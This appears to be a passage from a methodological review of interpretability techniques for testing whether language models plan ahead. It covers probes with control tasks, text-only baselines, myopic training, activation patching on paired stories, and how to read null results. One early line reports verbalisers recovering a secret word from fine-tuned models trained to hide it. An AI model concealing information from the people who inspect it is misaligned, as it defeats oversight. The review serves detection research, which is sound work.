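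Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. This is a problem for studying plans, because specific details would be better evidence of a plan than the theme of the next paragraph, which is often obvious from the text so far.

The choice of which positions to read also matters. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to 12 fine-tuned models that were hiding a secret word. The descriptions named the word at only 14–27% of positions, depending on the model.

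### When the model does something else

If a decoder writes "Anna will decline the job" and she accepts it in the finished story, we can't tell from the text whether the decoder guessed wrong or the model dropped a plan. The same problem arises when a probe predicts a fox in a story about an owl. As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, activations have no ground truth to check the description against. The description could even score well on embedding similarity, since both endings are about Anna and a job.

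Sampling more endings would show whether the model might have written that Anna declines, but a decoder that recovered only the preceding text could also have predicted that ending.

An intervention can test an unused option more directly. When "rabbit" was suppressed in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote "habit" instead. The edit to Opus 4.6's description replaced both words, so it could not show whether "habit" was a real alternative or just another rhyme supplied by the verbaliser. A test of this would have to remove only "rabbit" from the description and check whether the model then wrote "habit".

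## Telling a plan from a predictable continuation

A probe can easily decode the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model has no plan. In games, investigators had ways to rule out such cases. In chess, they used a weaker network to identify puzzles with obvious answers, and in Othello, the rules determined exactly which moves were legal on an edited board. For open-ended text, investigators have to build these checks themselves.

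### Random labels

A control task tests whether a probe could have learned its labels by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar links "dog" to its random tag, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag.

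| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but made memorising much easier. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

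A low selectivity score can have causes other than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the same probes were applied to an untrained model, so this accuracy also depends on the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are quite unlike natural language because the best possible solution to one is a lookup table.

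Control tasks also need adapting for plans. A planning label belongs to a whole prefix, and prefixes rarely recur, so a probe that memorised random labels for them couldn't use those labels on the test set. An investigator could instead assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the last word of a couplet's first line. If the probe learned these as easily as the real rhymes, it might only be memorising cue words. But selectivity can't show that the counting model isn't planning, because the model's activations contain the current number, from which all the later ones follow.

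### What the text already gives away

A text-only baseline can be weak or strong, and beating a strong one means more.

| Baseline | What it can use | What a probe that beats it has found |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies | Nothing about this prefix | Something specific to this text |
| Table of word pairs | The latest token | More than the end of a common phrase |
| Word counts | The vocabulary of the prefix | More than its topic |
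| Separate language model | The meaning of the whole prefix | Something that this model could not easily infer |

The separate model should be trained on the same labels as the probe. If it only predicted what it would write itself, it would miss the habits of the model under study, such as a tendency to write about foxes, and the baseline would be too weak.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied physics problems rather than plans, but compared their probe with eight alternatives. They wrote 155 sets of four prompts that differ in one irrelevant detail. One set asks for an object's kinetic energy and mentions a laboratory floor of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². The answer is always 36 J, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it only about 36% as much probability with the largest floor as with the smallest. Before the model answered,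 the probe had to predict whether a set would produce such a drop.

The probe ranked a sensitive set above an insensitive one 76.0% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a classifier given the words of the prompt. A classifier given the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which requires no access to activations, reached 72.7%, and Mishra and colleagues consider the probe only on par with it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe that predicted whether an answer would be correct was 2.4 points more accurate than the best prompt-based predictor, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions. Both differences are within the variation between test splits.

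A mixed test set can also inflate a probe's score. Mishra and colleagues tested a previously trained probe on 15 new sets of physics problems. It scored 82.0% overall, but only 67–69% when they compared sets with the same type of irrelevant detail, so part of the overall score came from telling the types apart. A probe for happy endings could likewise do well on a mixture of fairy tales and war reports by recognising the genre.

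#### A worked example

Suppose a probe predicts which of four animals will appear in a story. It is right 70% of the time, a text-only baseline is right 65% of the time, and chance is 25%. The probe beats chance by 45 points, but the baseline beats chance by 40 without using any activations. Only the remaining 5 points are evidence of information that the baseline could not get from the text.

Whether 5 points is a real difference depends on the number of test stories and on how often the two predictors disagree. Suppose there are 200 stories:

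| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 120 | 20 |
| **Probe wrong** | 10 | 50 |

The 170 stories on which both are right or both are wrong don't separate the predictors. The standard error of the difference comes mainly from the other 30:

√(20 + 10 − (20 − 10)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.027

The 95% interval for the probe's lead therefore runs from about −0.3 to 10.3 points, so there may be no lead. With 2,000 stories in the same proportions, the interval would run from 3.3 to 6.7 points. Mishra and colleagues estimate this kind of uncertainty by resampling their problems 10,000 times and scoring both predictors on each resample.

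Even if a probe reliably beat the baseline by 5 points, that would not establish a plan. A model's activations depend only on the prefix and the model's fixed weights, so a baseline that could run a copy of the model could match any probe. Beating a weaker baseline shows that the model has computed something that the baseline has not. A tie doesn't rule out a plan either, because a model can plan a predictable ending.

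### Information the model does not need

A probe can beat a good baseline and still find information that plays no part in the output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data was entirely in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. The researchers then probed the networks for tense on new sentences in both tenses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after training on a similar amount of mixed-tense data.

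Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% in both versions. In an artificial task, though, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks from scratch and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the input strings. The letter had nothing to do with the right answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. These networks are much smaller and simpler than current language models, but the results still show that a probe score doesn't measure whether a network uses the information the probe finds.

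### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Information about later text can be useful to the model without being a plan. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why activations at one token might help with later ones:

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something now that only later tokens need.
- **Breadcrumbs:** what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to help later.

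In the counting example, the current number is a breadcrumb because the model needs it to write the next number, and it is also enough to predict the rest.

Myopic training can test whether a model prepares for later tokens. In ordinary training, an error at token 20 adjusts the computation at token 20 and at the earlier tokens it attends to, so the model can learn to compute information early for later use, which is called pre-caching. Myopic training blocks the adjustment at earlier tokens. The model can still read earlier activations, but it isn't trained to make them useful later. The myopia gap, the amount by which the myopic model's loss exceeds the ordinary model's, measures how much pre-caching helps.

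#### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each step n, the network receives a random number x_n and a flag z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It must output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

When the flag is 0, the network only has to copy x_n. When it is 1, the network needs the sines of the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine when its number arrives is much easier than computing all ten at once.

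| Probability of the flag | Loss, myopic training | Loss, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.007 |

Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26, so the myopic networks learned very little. The ordinary networks prepared for later steps even when the flag was rare. When the flag's probability is 1%, there is a 90% chance that no later step will need a given sine. Linear probes found sin(10x_n) in the activations after the first layer. The probes couldn't have computed this sine from x_n themselves, because it has almost no linear relationship with x_n.

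#### Ordinary text

On ordinary text, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters did only slightly worse with myopic training, reaching a loss of 3.40 compared with 3.28 for ordinary training. A version that saw only the current token reached 5.33. Reading earlier tokens therefore lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets about 94% of that reduction. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models carry forward.

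The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But Wu and colleagues started these runs from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so the myopic versions may have kept some of the preparation learned earlier. They also cut all the training texts to 64 tokens, which is too short to reward preparation for a later page.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe a third source of information about the future, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps at one position, the model may also compute it at others where it has no use. In a network trained on Othello, circuit sharing contributed more than pre-caching to the representation of squares that did not affect the next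 legal moves.

They also trained tiny models on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a much larger gap than in GPT-2. Their version of myopic training blocks more of the learning signal, including some that teaches the model how to read earlier positions, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. Probes for grammar did about equally well on both kinds of model, so pre-caching must have helped with something other than simple syntax.

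Retraining a large model in this way is expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the finished model and computed a ratio:

Q = change in predictions for all later tokens / change in prediction for the next token

A high Q suggests pre-caching. The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. If pre-caching made those tokens predictable, the map should have relied on high-Q features. It relied more on low-Q features, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

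This is good evidence that probes' general ability to predict a few tokens ahead in ordinary text doesn't reflect planning. It is weaker evidence about particular plans, since a correlation across all features could hide a few that encode a rhyme or an ending. Both studies also used only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, whereas the open models that responded to changes at the newline in couplets had 9 and 27 billion.

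Pre-caching also differs from planning. A model that computes a sine early is preparing a value for later use, without choosing a future output. In Hanna and Ameisen's agreement task, the feature for "accountant" meets their definition of planning, but it also helps the model choose "an" as the very next token, so it is immediately useful, as a breadcrumb is. A small myopia gap therefore doesn't rule out this kind of planning.

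### Changing one thing in a story

To test whether a model uses a plan, an investigator needs two prefixes that differ in what the model should plan and in little else. For Leela, a program searched for suitable changes to the board, but in prose the investigator has to write the pair and check it.

Suppose that two stories about Anna's job offer differ in one word:

- Anna has until Friday to accept the job abroad. Her mother is **ill**. She reads the letter again and puts the kettle on.
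- Anna has until Friday to accept the job abroad. Her mother is **well**. She reads the letter again and puts the kettle on.

The two stories have the same length and topic. If "ill" and "well" are single tokens, every later position lines up, so the investigator can copy the activation at the final full stop of the "ill" story to the same place in the "well" story. The shared last sentence separates the clue from the place where the model might have stored a decision. After the patch, the model can still attend to the word "well", so the patch will work only if the stored information has an influence of its own.

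The investigator must first check that the change affects the ending. If Anna declines in 80 of 100 sampled endings to the "ill" story and in 25 of 100 endings to the "well" story, the difference is large enough to work with. A change that should not matter, such as making her mother tall or short, should leave the numbers about the same. Mishra and colleagues could use an algebra program to prove that a detail was irrelevant to their physics problems, but sampling is the only way to check this for a story.

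The two stories still differ in mood, and a patch that made the second one sadder might lead Anna to stay at home without transferring a decision. In a second pair of stories, she could have a cheerful reason to decline, such as a promotion in her present job. If activations from the promotion story also make her turn down the offer in the "well" story, sadness is no longer a good explanation.

One pair of prompts is not enough, and taking more samples from the same pair doesn't make up for it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B with only five pairs of couplet prompts, taking 20 samples from each. Treating those 100 samples as independent would have given a 95% interval of about 54–72% for the best newline patch. Ma and Rui instead resampled whole pairs, which gave a wider interval of 48–78% because some pairs worked much better than others.

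### Scoring the result

Without a list of legal moves, one can score a patch by how far it moves the outcome from one story's frequency to the other's:

recovery = (patched − original) / (other story − original)

If Anna declines in 60% of the patched stories, recovery is (60 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 64%. But an ending can change for the wrong reasons, so the score needs several other checks.

| Question | How to check |
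|---|---|
| Did the target appear? | Search for a word, or have a judge identify an event |
| Did the text stay coherent? | Have a judge rate it without knowing which texts were patched |
| Did the words in between adapt? | Hide the ending and ask which of two endings they suit better |
| Did a random change of equal size do less? | Add a random vector of the same length at the same place |

The third check serves the same purpose as the regeneration test for couplets. Hanna and Ameisen steered children's stories towards a target word, using a program to check for the word and Claude 4 Sonnet to judge coherence. They then read a sample of the outputs that passed, to confirm that they were coherent and see whether the earlier words had changed to fit the target.

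These checks should apply to each output, not just to the averages. If 60% of outputs contain the target and 80% are coherent, as few as 40% may meet both criteria. The unpatched stories need the same scoring, since some of them will lead up to the target by chance.

The comparison with random changes matters because any large disturbance can change a story. Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads in 20 sets of problems where the irrelevant detail had a strong effect. On a scale where 1 means the effect disappears, the average score was 1.870, compared with 0.021 for random changes of the same size. The contrast is convincing, but a score well above 1 means the intervention often reversed the effect instead of removing it. Capping each set's score at 1 gives an average of 0.969.

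A random vector may also be too weak a control, because it need not resemble anything the model normally computes. Mishra and colleagues therefore added controls that used activations from unrelated problems and from problems with the same answer. They also disabled heads in another layer, and measured accuracy on 40 other sets to check for general damage. In Anna's case, an equivalent control would be an activation from a story about a shipwreck. If that made her decline as often as the activation from the "ill" story did, the patch would not have transferred a decision about the job.

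### When an experiment finds nothing

A null result has several possible explanations besides the absence of a plan.

| Explanation | What to try |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Probe for a broader property, such as a rhyme sound instead of a word |
| The position is wrong, or the plan is in several places | Patch several positions, layers or heads together |
| The code is nonlinear | Use a small nonlinear probe with a control task, or patch the whole activation |
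| The effect is too small for the sample | Report the largest effect that the data allow |

The colour labels in Othello were the wrong labels, and they made a linear code look nonlinear. Patching a whole activation avoids both problems because the investigator doesn't have to know what the activation encodes or how. But patching can miss a plan if the model has copies of it elsewhere, which is one reason the failed patch in the story-animal task doesn't settle whether the model had chosen the animal.

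Ma and Rui searched for the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma-3-27B. Patching single heads at the newline had no measurable effect, and patching the top two or three together had almost none, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples. An investigator who stopped at three would have wrongly concluded that these heads did not matter.

Small samples can hide an effect too. If Anna's decision changes in 2 of 100 patched stories and 2 of 100 controls, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −4 to +4 percentage points. This rules out a strong influence at that position but not a weak one.

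Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If an investigator removes a property from the activations and the model performs as well as before, the model did not need that property. This inference holds only if the removal is complete, and their own attempts did not fully succeed.

Before reading much into a null result, an investigator can test the method on a case where it should succeed, such as couplets in Gemma-3-27B, where patching activations at the newline is known to change the rhyme. If the method fails to detect the rhyme there, its failure to find a plan in an essay is very weak evidence that the essay had none.
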